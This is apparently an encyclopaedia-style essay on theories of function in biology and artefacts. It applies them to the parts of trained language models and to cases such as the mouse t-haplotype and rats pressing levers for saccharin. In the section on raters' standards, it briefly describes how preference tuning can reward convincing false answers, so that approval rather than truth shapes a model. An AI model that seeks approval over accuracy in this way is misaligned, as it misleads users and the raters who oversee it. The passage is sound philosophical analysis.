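In 1993 Millikan suggested that when a trait takes on a new job that selection never shaped it for, that job is one of its proper functions. Sea turtles, for example, dig nests with flippers that evolved for swimming. She now thinks it would be a mistake to call digging a proper function of the flippers, and refers to her exchange with Preston on this point. Derived functions also bring back the problem of physical support. If an eccentric builds a machine out of an old motorbike to control the neighbours' thoughts, Millikan's theory seems to give it the derived function of controlling thoughts because he built it to do so, even though it cannot.

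### Longy's single theory

Longy wants one theory that covers both organisms and artefacts and makes functions objective. She calls a property subjective if it could change while everything except people's thoughts stayed the same. On the intentional account, a new device's function is subjective, because it would be different if the designer had thought differently. Longy also doubts that anyone could separate artefacts with intended functions from those with selected ones. A single spacecraft may contain parts engineers planned on paper, parts they chose by testing, and parts other industries have used for decades.

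To deal with new inventions, she treats inventing partly as discovering. Suppose Andrea makes a sharp tool because she has realised that a tool of that shape can cut neat holes in felt. The shape could do this before anyone made such a tool. Longy therefore thinks we can say that the tool exists because things of its kind can cut felt, without mentioning Andrea's thoughts. In her proposal, an item has the proper function F only if it belongs to a real kind, meaning a group whose members are alike because of shared causes or properties, such that

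- members of the kind have some probability *p*, greater than 0 and less than 1, of being able to do F in the right circumstances,
- the causes and conditions that make the group a real kind determine *p*, and
- the item is there because members of the kind have this probability of being able to do F.

A malformed heart can meet these conditions, since most hearts can pump. So can a badly built zip if its design usually works. For the nazar and the mind-controlling motorbike, *p* is 0, so they do not have the functions their makers intended. For the motorbike, this seems a better result than the one Millikan's theory gives.

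The failed zip is harder to judge because the verdict depends on how broadly we describe its kind, as it did for the first dark moth. If the kind includes every device with two rows of interlocking teeth, *p* is well above 0, but if it includes only devices with exactly the flaw that makes this one jam, *p* is 0. Longy requires shared causes, which excludes arbitrary groupings but doesn't decide between these two, because Sundback's general idea and his faulty drawing both helped cause the prototype.

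It is also doubtful that the proposal is a single theory. Hearts are there because earlier hearts pumped, whereas Andrea's tool is there because she noticed what it could do. Both are there because of a capacity, but the heart's capacity had its effect through selection and the tool's through Andrea's intention, so the old distinction between the two remains. Longy offers only necessary conditions, because she suspects that sufficient ones would depend partly on practical interests. A similar question arises for Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations*, which proposes a theory with a single clause for organisms and technology. On this theory, an item has a function if the explanation of its origin places it under a norm to produce some effect and thereby help its producer reach a state that the producer tends towards. For an artefact, the producer is usually a person with a goal.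 But Capraru requires that the item's precursors have helped in this way, and it is not obvious what the precursors of the first zip were.

### Makers and users

A user can put a thing to a use its maker didn't intend without changing what it is for. In one of Longy's examples, Mary keeps an Italian coffee machine only as an ornament and never makes coffee with it, but it is still a coffee machine. Her use affects only that machine, and no manufacturer responds to it. With pipe cleaners, enough people wanted them for the new use that it began to explain why shops stocked them and factories made more. Users' purposes can thus become part of the selection history of later items, as also happened with aspirin.

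Makers and users may also want different things from the same successful product. Artiga mentions bug zappers, which people buy to reduce the number of mosquitoes. Preston cites evidence that they are not very good at this and might even increase the number nearby. If so, reducing mosquitoes is a phantom function, and zappers continue to be produced because they kill insects, which helps to sell them and so earns the manufacturer money. A zapper that kills insects but is never sold works properly, although it fails to do what the manufacturer made it for.

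## Functions of the parts of trained neural networks

A neural network is a program made of very many simple connected units. Engineers decide how many units there are, how they connect and what task to train them on, and a training procedure then sets the strength of every connection. Unlike the parts of a bug zapper, which its makers chose, a part of a trained network may therefore do something specific and useful although nobody planned it. Philosophers who think such parts have functions usually trace those functions to the training, which raises the question of whether training is a kind of selection.

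### How training changes a network

Each connection multiplies the signal it carries by a number called its weight. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may have more than 100 billion weights. In pre-training, the first phase of training, the model receives a passage from a huge collection of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the model would assign a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next.

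The size of the mistake is the loss, *L*. In language models it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. With a probability of 0.2 the loss is 1.61, and with 0.3 it is 1.20. For each weight *w*, the procedure calculates the gradient ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if *w* were slightly larger. It then changes the weight by the rule

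w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η is a small positive number. A weight goes down if raising it would increase the loss, and up if raising it would reduce the loss. The procedure changes all the weights at once, moves on to new text and does the same again, many thousands of times. This is gradient descent.

A part of a trained neural network could be a single weight, a single unit or a pattern of activity across many units. In a post on the formats of representation in language models, Fintan Mallory assumes that networks can come to represent their training data, or more general features of it, and asks which parts carry the representations. Single weights are the easiest parts to calculate with, but most philosophical claims about functions in networks concern patterns of activity.

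### One network at a time

Natural selection works on rival variants, but gradient descent repeatedly overwrites a single set of weights. We could still treat the successive versions of the network as a lineage, since each version meets Millikan's and Kingsbury's conditions for a copy of the previous one. But every version has exactly one successor, however well or badly it does the task, so a useful part does not cause its version to leave more copies than a rival. The part could still have a function under a theory modelled on Buller's weak theory, but not under theories that require selection over alternatives.

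Gradient descent also differs from trial and error, in which the action comes before its result, as when Eric the rat pressed the lever and then got the food. The gradient measures how the loss would change if a weight were slightly different, and the procedure changes the weight without first testing the altered network. Griffiths describes designing as a competition among forms that nobody builds. Training resembles designing in this respect, except that the forms are compared by calculation rather than in someone's mind.

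Some engineers train networks by selection. An evolutionary algorithm might begin with 100 networks whose weights differ at random, score each one on the task, discard the worst 80, and make five copies of each survivor with small random changes. After many rounds, a part may be common because networks that had it scored better. If so, it has a direct proper function by Millikan's definition.

Yet comparing variants can produce the same changes as gradient descent. Suppose a program makes many variants of a network by adding a small random amount ε to one weight, where ε has a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². The loss of each variant is roughly L + ε ∂L/∂w. If the program multiplies each variant's loss by its ε and takes the average, the term in *L* disappears, because ε averages 0, and what remains is

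average of (ε × loss of the variant) ≈ σ² ∂L/∂w

On average, a program that moves the weight away from each variant in proportion to that variant's loss makes the same kind of change as gradient descent.

Two networks could therefore pass through nearly the same series of weights, one by comparing variants and the other by calculating each change. A theory that requires competing variants could assign functions only to the parts of the first. Selection-history theorists already accept that physically identical things can differ in function. They deny a function to Swampman's heart, for example, because it has no relevant history. But both networks have a history of improving at the same task, and the useful parts of both are there because they help with it. It is hard to see why trying out variants should matter so much.

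### What keeps a weight in place

Garson's theory allows a thing to gain a function by outlasting its rivals, without any copying. Under the simple rule, however, the fact that a weight has lasted tells us little. A weight that makes no difference to the loss has a gradient of 0, so it keeps whatever value it started with. Many engineers change this by adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

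w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

Let η and λ both be 0.1, so that ηλ is 0.01. A useless weight then loses 1 per cent of its current value at each step. After 460 steps it has about 1 per cent of its original value (0.99⁴⁶⁰).

Now suppose a weight helps and the loss is 0.45(w − 1)², which is lowest when *w* is 1. The gradient is 0.9(w − 1). When *w* is 0.9, the gradient is −0.09, so the second term of the rule adds 0.1 × 0.09, or 0.009. Decay subtracts 0.01 × 0.9, which is also 0.009, so the weight stays at 0.9 as long as the task stays the same.

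The useful weight remains because it reduces the loss. The useless one did nothing, so it has shrunk almost to zero, much as the eyes of cave animals have shrunk. Griffiths used a period to decide which selection is recent, and for networks that period could be the number of steps a useless weight takes to shrink. This depends on the settings; if ηλ is 0.0001, a useless weight takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1 per cent of its initial value.

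This is not yet selection in Garson's sense, which requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances of lasting. The two weights, like rocks on a beach, don't affect each other in this way. The useful weight would have stayed at 0.9 whether or not the other had decayed. Taken alone, it also resembles the leaking hose, because its own effect keeps it in place and nothing competes with it.

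Weights that contribute to the same output affect one another. Suppose that two connections carry signals of strength 2 and 1 to one unit, whose output should be 1. The output is 2w₁ + w₂, and the loss is 0.45(2w₁ + w₂ − 1)². With the same settings as before, the weights settle at about 0.39 and 0.20. Without the first connection, the second weight would have settled at 0.9. The connection with the stronger signal removes most of the error, leaving little to counteract the decay of the other weight. If the engineers instead subtract a small fixed *amount* at each step, the weaker connection's weight falls to zero, much as all but one of the synapses on a newborn rat's muscle fibre disappear.

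Garson could therefore count some training as selection among connections. But to satisfy his latest definition of a population, he would have to treat the remaining error as a resource that the connections share. That is hard to justify, because a connection does not take up error the way a synapse takes up a growth factor. Many other changes during training are closer to what he calls construction, which on his account creates no new functions.

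### Stabilization by feedback

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes a broader condition. An outcome is *stabilized* if a system produces it now because producing it in the past led to natural selection, helped the organism to survive, or brought feedback from which the system learned. Shea also requires the outcome to be robust, meaning that the system can produce it from a range of inputs and conditions. Learning from feedback does not require anything to be copied or to compete with rivals. Gradient descent easily counts as such learning, because it changes the weights according to a loss that measures how good the output was.

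The condition excludes the leaking hose, since the leak involves no learning and the hose is not an organism. But it does so by listing the processes that count, which leaves open what they have in common that the hose lacks. It also applies primarily to what the whole network achieves, so finding a part's function requires a causal-role analysis of what the part contributed to that achievement, as it does for a bear's coat.

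Millikan's account of derived functions gives a similar result without claiming that training is selection. Engineers have kept copying gradient descent into new programs because it produces networks that do their tasks. Gradient descent therefore has the function of producing weights that reduce the loss, and the weights it produces have the derived function of helping to reduce the loss.

On either view, a part of a language model can have the function of helping to predict text. That function seems unrelated to dogs, elections or anything else the text is about.

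### From text to the world

Butlin (2023), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, applied a theory related to teleosemantics to language models and was sceptical because predicting the next token is a task about relations between words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree that prediction is a model's *proximate* function. They argue that a model can also have *ultimate* functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, and that some of these concern the world.

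The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote that it was less clear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, and pointed to Shea's view that learning may be enough. Shea's view seems safer, since gradient descent has so little in common with competition among variants.

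Their main argument concerns preference tuning, a later phase of training. In one common form, people rank several of the model's answers to the same question by norms such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Engineers train a second network to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well by those predictions. If the raters prefer true answers, a state that carries information about the world can last through the tuning because it helps to produce them. The state then has the function of carrying that information, and it fails when the model says something false. The model need not be very reliable for this to hold. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does them little harm, but their alarm is still about predators.

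In a Brains Blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say more tentatively that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. People can describe the same situation in many ways, so tracking situations takes less storage than memorising all the wordings. Training may therefore favour states that track what the text is about.

The best evidence they cite is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found patterns in its activity that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held a piece belonging to the player about to move, or held an opponent's piece. When they altered a pattern so that an opponent's piece became the player's own, the network predicted moves that fitted the altered board. The network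 therefore uses these patterns to predict the next move, so they do more than correlate with the board.

This makes it likely that the patterns have the function of tracking something, but what they track is less certain. The list of moves completely determines the position, so any pattern that tracked the board in training necessarily also tracked a complicated property of the list. If these are one property under two descriptions, like being three-sided and being three-angled, then Othello-GPT doesn't show that training on text can give a network the function of tracking anything beyond text. Most facts about the world are different, because any amount of text about them can be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case because their rules are fixed and exact, and they expect pre-training to produce such functions only in limited domains.

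Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider functions that last no longer than a conversation. A user can give a language model a few colour names with the numbers computers use for them, and the model may then supply the numbers for a new colour without any change to its weights. They count this as learning because some researchers have found that the model's internal calculations work like a temporary form of gradient descent. But the activity that produces the new answer has not succeeded before, and the model may get no feedback afterwards, so a derived function fits the case better. Training produced mechanisms that help the model continue the pattern in whatever examples it receives, and the temporary activity gets its function from them, as the chameleon's new colour does from the mechanism in its skin.

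### Standards borrowed from raters

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2023) accepts that training is genuine selection but asks what it selects for. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from 2026.) A frog whose visual system misses flies goes hungry. By contrast, a language model's answers succeed if they are good pieces of language, and in preference tuning the raters decide whether they are. The raters know the world through living in it, but they give the model only a score. Cojocariu concludes that the model's history of selection gets its connection to the world through the raters.

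A trait can have a function even when someone else set the standard by which it was selected. Shepherds needed their sheep in the pen, so they bred sheepdogs from animals that herded well. The sheepdog's crouching and circling still has the selected effect of moving sheep, because that effect explains why sheepdogs now behave this way.

The point about scores is harder to answer. If shepherds had judged dogs by how keen they looked, they would have bred keen-looking dogs. Similarly, raters who cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one will reward both. Approval keeps a state in place, and truth helps only to the extent that raters recognise it. Where raters check the facts, the model wins approval by giving true answers, so truth and approval belong to the same causal chain. This raises the same dispute as the frog case. On Neander's later theory, a state's content depends on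 what the earlier states were sensitive to, and a model that receives only text is sensitive to features of text. On Millikan's theory, content depends on what condition had to hold for the users of the signal to succeed, and this could be the truth of the answer.

Cojocariu's other objection is that nothing in a language model changes when the world does, whereas the frog's detector stops firing if someone removes the fly. If settlers took a model trained on Earth to Mars, their own use of words such as "outside" and "heavy" would soon adapt to the lack of breathable air and the weak gravity. But the model would keep recommending a step outside for fresh air until engineers retrained it on what the settlers wrote.

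However, a person's belief about a friend's address doesn't change when the friend moves either. It changes when the person hears about the move, and such news would change the model too. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar comparison with what people know about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. They concede that a language model differs substantially from living things because it depends completely on people's contact with the world. That doesn't settle whether the difference matters for function. None of the main definitions of a selected effect mentions present contact, so Cojocariu is adding a condition. Cojocariu thinks the condition was always there, and that nobody noticed it because every organism meets it. That may be true of how the theories arose, but Cojocariu would need a further argument to show that a state without such contact cannot have a function.

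The objection applies less directly to some newer systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe models for controlling robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's bodily states and records of its movements. They claim that some internal states persist through this training because they help the robot choose actions with the intended results. Such states persist because of the physical results of the robot's actions, and not only because of raters' judgments of text. Cojocariu would still say that adding a camera is not enough, because animals learn from a series of encounters in which something matters to them, while these networks learn from large batches of data.

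### Functions from present use

One could instead set the history aside and derive the functions of a network's parts from its engineers' intentions, as with other artefacts. But engineers do not know what most of the parts do. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Hurshman (2024) argued that the components of such opaque networks have no functions of this kind, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

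The abstract accepts the premise but not the conclusion. It proposes *deployment functions*, which come in two steps:

- a system has the deployment function G if people design, deploy or use it to do G, and
- a component has the deployment function F if it contributes to G by doing F.

The second step requires no beliefs about the component. Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater, and modern researchers have found that certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in seawater. According to the abstract, the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates.

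This is Cummins's analysis, except that the people who use the thing choose the capacity, rather than the theorist, so it avoids Millikan's complaint about the washing machine. But Roman concrete does little to distinguish the new theory from the historical ones. If builders kept using the recipe because earlier harbour walls had lasted, then the minerals were there partly because they had prevented cracks, which makes preventing cracks a selected effect. The first wall would be a better test, because its minerals would have a deployment function at once but no function on a theory that requires earlier successes.

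Deployment functions are also meant to allow for malfunction, which occurs when a component fails to make its characteristic contribution. Read strictly, the definition assigns the function F only to a component that *does* F, so a broken component would lose its function, as on Cummins's theory. The word "characteristic" suggests a comparison with something else. A chatbot is easy to compare because the company runs many copies of the same weights, and a damaged copy can fail to do what the others do. But a component that never worked in any copy has no such standard to fall short of. Also, the first step counts any use, so a chatbot has the function of writing a forged letter as soon as someone uses it for that, which removes Vermaas and Houkes's distinction between proper and accidental functions.

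The abstract's main argument is that researchers who study the insides of networks want to predict and fix failures, so they care much more about how a component affects the tasks people use the model for now than about what kept it in place during training. This is right about many of their aims, but a part's history can help explain its present failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite McCoy and colleagues (2024), who start from the fact that engineers trained the models to predict text and show that the statistics of the training text strongly shape what the models do, which someone trying to fix a model would miss if they knew only its present task.

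### One component in three stages

A language model might have a pattern of activity, K, that occurs when a question has a popular wrong answer. For example, many people think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but it is Canberra.

1. In pre-training, K comes to make "Sydney" more probable as the next word, because writers often made this mistake and K therefore helps to predict what they wrote.
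2. In preference tuning, raters reward the answer "Canberra". Training changes the connections that lead out of K, so that K now makes "Sydney" less probable when someone asks for the capital.
3. A quiz company then uses the finished chatbot to write tempting wrong answers for multiple-choice questions. K helps the chatbot to pick out "Sydney" as a suitable one. No weights change.

The theories assign K these functions:

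| Theory | After pre-training | After preference tuning | In the company's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan, direct function | none | none | none |
| Millikan, derived function from the training procedure | help to predict text | help to give answers that score well | as after tuning |
| Garson | help to predict text, if K outlasted rivals | help to give answers that score well, if K's new connections outlasted rivals | as after tuning |
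| Shea | contribute to predicting text | contribute to answers that score well | as after tuning |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | help to predict text, and perhaps carry information about common mistakes | carry information about which answer is false | as after tuning |
| Deployment functions | help with whatever people want the model for at this stage | help to answer truthfully, if the developer wants that | help to write tempting wrong answers |

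K could still acquire a direct function on Millikan's theory. If companies made further copies of this model rather than others because K made it good at quizzes, K would be in the later copies because of what it did in the earlier ones. Describing K as responding to popular mistakes is also only an approximation. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the states of such models may track features of the world that do not match human concepts, because the models' training is so unlike a human life.

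Some traces of the first stage would probably survive the second. Suppose that a few connections served only to make "Sydney" more probable and are no longer useful during the tuning, which lasts 2,000 steps with ηλ at 0.0001. Decay alone would leave them at about 82 per cent of their strength. On a theory that counts only recent usefulness, they would be vestigial, like the human appendix, although they might still occasionally cause the model to answer "Sydney".

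K's function for the quiz company does not depend on any of this. The company may never have heard of K, and K acquired the function without any change in the network. If the company closes and nobody else uses the model for quizzes, K loses the function that day, even though the weights have not changed.

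## One item under several standards

A philosopher who accepts pluralism about functions may hold any of three views:

- *Concept pluralism*: the word "function" has more than one legitimate meaning in science.
- *Process pluralism*: more than one kind of selection process creates functions, for example natural selection, trial-and-error learning and competition between synapses.
- *Pluralism about standards*: one item can fall under several functional standards, each relative to a selection process, and none of them overrides the rest.

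Concept pluralism does not entail pluralism about standards. If biologists use "function" sometimes for a selected effect and sometimes for a causal role, the heart has the function of pumping in the first sense and many functions in the second, including making the sound a doctor listens for. But on Cummins's definition a part has a causal role only while it can perform it, so only the selected effect sets a standard that the heart can fail to meet.

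Process pluralism does not entail that any one item falls under several standards either. Natural selection might create only the functions of organs, and learning only the functions of habits. Two kinds of process would then create functions, but no organ or habit would fall under two standards.

One can also accept conflicting standards without giving "function" several meanings. Millikan meant her definition of proper function to cover organs, learned behaviour, customs and artefacts "univocally", in a single sense, but she thinks the purposes it covers can conflict. In a review of her book *Varieties of Meaning*, Trakakis contrasts a person's intention not to blink with the purpose of the blink reflex, which is to keep objects out of the eye. Millikan puts the two purposes on an equal footing because she traces both to some form of selection. However, the intention and the reflex are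 two items with one function each, and pluralism about standards requires a single item that falls under both conflicting standards.

### Two meanings in one science

According to Davini's *Function Pluralism in Biology* (2022), the vast majority of philosophers of biology are now concept pluralists, but they disagree about which fields each meaning of "function" belongs to. Most hold what Garson calls between-discipline pluralism, the view that the selected-effect meaning belongs mainly to evolutionary biology and the causal-role meaning to fields such as physiology, neuroscience and ecology. Garson defends within-discipline pluralism, the view that biologists in any of these fields may use either meaning, depending on whether they are asking why something is there or how it works.

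One argument for dividing the meanings of "function" by field is that many biologists never mention selection. When Kathleen Prudic and her colleagues studied butterfly eyespots, for example, they only wanted to show that the spots help butterflies survive now, by drawing attacks away from vital organs. Another argument is that some things with functions have no suitable history of selection. Ecologists assign functions to soil types and to groups of organisms, but a local community of species does not compete with other communities or leave daughter communities that resemble it.

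Garson replies that it proves little when biologists don't mention selection. Scientists who say that one event caused another seldom mention what would have happened otherwise, but their claim may still depend on it. If Neander is right that selected effects make good sense of the normal body physiologists describe, physiologists may rely on selection without mentioning it. Biologists may also study a trait's present effects because that is the most convenient way to find out what selection favoured.

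These replies show that we cannot tell what biologists mean by "function" from their field alone. But they leave open how often physiologists rely on selection, because physiologists could instead base their idea of a normal body on what parts typically contribute, as Boorse does. Garson also argues that selection within a lifetime creates functions in psychology, immunology and neuroscience. That argument doesn't cover soils and communities, so causal roles may still be the usual meaning in ecology.

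### How much of the genome is functional?

In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, which catalogues the elements of human DNA, announced that over 80 per cent of the human genome is functional. Many biologists had thought that most of it was "junk", and Davini gives the Human Genome Project's estimate of the functional share as less than 15 per cent.

The dispute was largely about how to infer a function. One method is to delete or silence a stretch of DNA and see which effect on the organism disappears. Many biologists who use this method believe the effect contributed to the fitness of ancestors and explains why the DNA is there. According to critics, ENCODE instead treated a stretch as functional if a cell copied it into RNA or it took part in some other detectable interaction. Dan Graur and Ford Doolittle, among others, objected that this test was far too liberal. Some critics added that ENCODE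 had confused selected effects with causal roles.

Members of ENCODE replied in 2014 that both meanings of "function" matter in molecular biology and that biologists should recognise both. This is a reasonable claim about the word, but it does not show that there is little junk in the genome. If "junk" means DNA that selection did not keep for what it does, a stretch can be chemically active and still be junk. Activity alone also does not establish a causal role in Cummins's sense, which requires contributing to a capacity we want to explain.

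Process pluralism complicates the count further. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that copy themselves and insert the copies elsewhere in the genome. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) note in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* that they form the largest single fraction of many genomes. Most are parasitic, although some have become essential to the organisms that carry them. An element that is common because it copies itself has a selected effect, even if it does nothing for the person who carries it. So someone who counts only selected effects still has to decide whether to include selection among elements within a genome or only selection among people.

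### Using both meanings together

Cusimano and Sterner, in *Integrative Pluralism for Biological Function*, think Garson still treats the two meanings as answers to separate questions. They argue that some questions require both. One example is the gene LCT, which makes the enzyme that breaks down lactose, the sugar in milk. Biologists need a selected effect to explain why people had the gene before they took up farming, and a causal role to explain what the enzyme contributes to an adult's digestion of milk. But they also ask why the gene's function changed in some herding populations. The answer has to explain both what the enzyme could do in an adult's gut and how doing it came to affect who left more descendants.

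The same combination occurs in explanations of new proteins. Many proteins are so well suited to one chemical reaction that any single mutation that suited them to another would make them worse at the first. If a mutation duplicates the gene, one copy can keep making the old protein while the other changes. Biologists then need to know what the changed protein can do, and whether selection favoured it for doing that.

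Cusimano and Sterner adapt this idea from Sandra Mitchell, who showed how biologists studying insect colonies combine models that would contradict one another if each were taken as a full description. Their proposal fits the practice well, but a selection-history theorist can accept it without much change. Griffiths and Buller had already held that we find a selected effect by working out the causal role it played in the ancestors. The proposal is also about how biologists combine explanations, not about what counts as failure. On a selection-history theory, whether an adult who cannot digest milk has a defect still depends on whether selection favoured digesting milk in adulthood among that person's ancestors.

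### A chromosome that biases its own inheritance

A parent with two variants of a gene normally passes each to half of its offspring. The segregation distorter of fruit flies, the case behind Neander's clause about fitness, breaks this rule. Chevin and Hospital (2006) note in *The Hitchhiking Effect of an Autosomal Meiotic Drive Gene* that selection strongly favours such a variant whatever it does to the carrier's fitness.

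Presgraves and colleagues give measurements for other species. In maize, an abnormal version of chromosome 10 reaches about 70 to 83 per cent of the offspring when the female parent has one copy. Plants with two copies produce less seed. In house mice, the t-haplotype is a set of gene variants on chromosome 17 that mice inherit together. Males with one copy pass it to 90 to 100 per cent of their offspring. Two copies kill the mouse or make it sterile, depending on the version.

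The t-haplotype appears to work like a poison and its antidote. Early in sperm development, its genes make products that can affect all of a male's sperm and disrupt a protein needed for swimming. Only the sperm that carry the haplotype have an altered form of this protein, which resists the disruption and partly restores their swimming. The other sperm swim badly and are less likely to reach an egg.

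A simple model shows how a harmful variant can stay common in this way. Suppose that two copies always kill the embryo and that one copy does no harm. Females pass the haplotype to half of their offspring, and males pass it to a share *k*. If *h* is the share of adults that carry it, the population settles when

h = 1 − √(1/k − 1)

With fair inheritance, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 0, so the variant disappears. With *k* at 0.9, *h* is two thirds. Then 60 per cent of sperm (2/3 × 0.9) and a third of eggs (2/3 × 1/2) carry the haplotype, so one embryo in five gets two copies and dies. The 53.3 per cent of embryos that get one copy make up two thirds of the 80 per cent that survive, so the share of carriers stays the same. Wild populations have fewer carriers, from none to about 30 per cent, so the model probably leaves out some of the haplotype's harmful effects.

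The haplotype is there because it disables rival sperm. Disabling them is therefore a selected effect on any definition without Neander's clause about fitness, and a copy that could not do it would be defective by that standard. It is less clear that the haplotype also *fails* a standard. Its distorting genes harm mice, but a gene can do harm without malfunctioning, as a healthy tapeworm harms its host. Selection never favoured these genes for helping mice, so helping mice is not their function. The conflict so far is between these genes and the sperm they disable, whose function is to fertilise eggs.

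The case for a second standard is stronger if we consider the haplotype as a whole. It descends from an ordinary chromosome 17, whose genes were selected because they helped to build a mouse. Five inversions, stretches of DNA that now run the other way round, prevent it from exchanging genes with the ordinary version, and it has accumulated mutations that kill or sterilise mice with two copies. The haplotype therefore succeeds at biasing inheritance but fails at some of what its ancestors were selected for. One could object that some of its genes succeed and others fail, so each gene falls under only one standard. But mice inherit these genes as a block, and biologists explain how common the whole block is, so it seems reasonable to count it as one item.

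### A lever press for saccharin

Rats will press a lever to get a saccharin solution, which tastes sweet but gives no nourishment. The psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby argued in 1950 that the taste is rewarding in itself, because hungry animals kept responding to saccharin. If the rats had merely learned to associate sweetness with food, the habit should have faded when no food followed.

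Like Eric's lever pressing, the press has the direct function of getting its reward on both Garson's theory and Millikan's. Here the reward is the solution. On Millikan's theory, the press also has a derived function, which comes from the evolved mechanism that makes sweet tastes rewarding. Swithers and Davidson suggest that animals may use sweetness to predict how many calories a food contains. If the mechanism evolved to get rats to eat nourishing food, the press succeeds by the standard of the rat's own learning but fails by the evolved standard. The press cannot be divided into a part that succeeds and a part that fails, as the mouse's chromosome can.

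The conflict can harm the rat. In 1967 the psychologist Elliot Valenstein found that rats on restricted food preferred saccharin to a weak glucose solution, which would have given them some energy. He later noted that rats do not always show this preference, but that when they do, it may cause avoidable starvation.

Someone could deny the conflict by saying that the reward mechanism is for finding sweet things, not food, a choice like the one in the frog case. An experiment by Garvin Holman gives some evidence for food. According to Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, then received a nutritive diet directly into the stomach, and they learned to prefer that flavour. So what rats learn to like depends partly on nourishment they have not tasted, as one would expect if their reward learning evolved to get them fed. This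 does not prove that the preference for sweetness has the same function, but it gives us some reason to describe that function in terms of food.

### Naming the process

The simplest way to deal with both cases is to say which process each standard comes from. The t-haplotype is working relative to competition among sperm, but some of its genes are failing relative to selection among mice. The rat's press is a success relative to its learning, but a failure relative to the evolution of rats. These statements are compatible, just as a passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track. The same treatment would work for pattern K in a language model, which first helped the model predict a popular mistake and later helped it avoid that mistake.

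*Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* gives a reason to expect such conflicts. The rule, named after the biologist George Williams, is that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. Cancer is an example, because selection among cell lineages within a body can favour cells that harm the body. The rule also suggests a limit on the number of standards. A stomach acquires a new function only if some process favoured stomachs for the relevant effect, not whenever someone takes an interest in that effect.

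There may still be many such processes. Millikan (2021), in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, asks how the purposes of genes and of people relate to those of memes: tunes, fashions, techniques and other things that spread because people copy them. A greeting that someone copies from neighbours could have one function as a meme and another in that person's plans.

Some philosophers think these purposes differ in kind. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, a reply to Millikan, uses the distinction between proximate causes, which act in an animal now, and ultimate causes, which lie in its evolutionary past. It argues that people's intentions are proximately purposeful, while the neural mechanisms behind them are ultimately purposeful, so the intentions do not reduce to the mechanisms. If a rat can intend anything, getting the sweet drink would be its proximate purpose and nourishment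 the ultimate one. This distinction helps keep the standards apart, but it does not make either more important.

### Ranking the standards

A theorist who wants a single answer needs a rule for deciding which process counts. Four possible rules give these results:

| The standard that counts comes from | t-haplotype | Press for saccharin |
|---|---|---|
| the more recent process | no answer, since both processes act in every generation | success |
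| the process that produced the other one | no answer, since neither produced the other | failure |
| selection within an organism | success | success |
| selection among whole organisms | failure | failure |

If the more recent standard takes priority, the standard set by the rat's learning overrides the one set by its evolution. A rat that starves while pressing for saccharin would then have made no mistake, which is hard to believe. Theories that count only recent selection don't support this ranking, because their time limits determine whether a standard still applies, not which of two current standards prevails.

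Ranking by origin has a better rationale. Natural selection produced the rat's ability to learn because learning helped rats survive and reproduce, so a habit that helps with neither is a case of learning gone wrong. Artiga says much the same about the mouse that learned to avoid blackberries. But natural selection also produced people's ability to plan. If that ability evolved because it helped people leave descendants, then by this rule a couple who use contraception successfully have failed overall, a conclusion few people would accept.

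The two rules about levels settle both cases, but in opposite ways, so we need a reason to prefer one of them. Biologists' usage favours the whole organism, since they do not normally call the distortion of inheritance a function. However, selection occurred among both mice and sperm, and the history alone does not show that selection among mice matters more. Anyone who favours the organism must also explain why the rule stops there. A rule that always favoured the larger unit would put a honeybee colony above the bee and, where there had been selection among still larger groups, those groups above the colony.

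### One standard for the whole system

The organisational account seems to set a single standard for everything in the body. A part has a function if it helps maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. Disabling rival sperm does not help keep a mouse alive, and pressing for saccharin uses energy without supplying any, so neither seems to be a function.

But Winning points out that Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who defend the account, accept that it can give conflicting functions. Whether and how a system maintains itself depends on which "regime of self-maintenance" one has in mind, so they make functions relative to a description of the regime. For example, a nursing rat loses bone as its body puts calcium into milk. This weakens the mother but helps continue the organisation in her young. Winning thinks making functions relative to regimes solves the problem but makes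 the notion of function less interesting.

Li (2026) argues in *Relational Normativity* that selected-effects and organisational theories are not really rivals, because selection explains how facts about functions arose historically and organisation explains how a living thing realises them. A claim that a part ought to do something is always relative to the living system as a whole. Such a claim has force only when the system is fragile, meaning that a part could fail, perhaps irreversibly, and that its failure would threaten the system's existence.

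This gives a sensible answer for the starving rat, whose pressing threatens its life. The same press by a well-fed rat is harmless, so the standard would not apply. Harm may plausibly determine how much a failure matters, but not whether there is a failure. If one of a person's two healthy kidneys stops working, the person may be in no danger, but the kidney has still failed.

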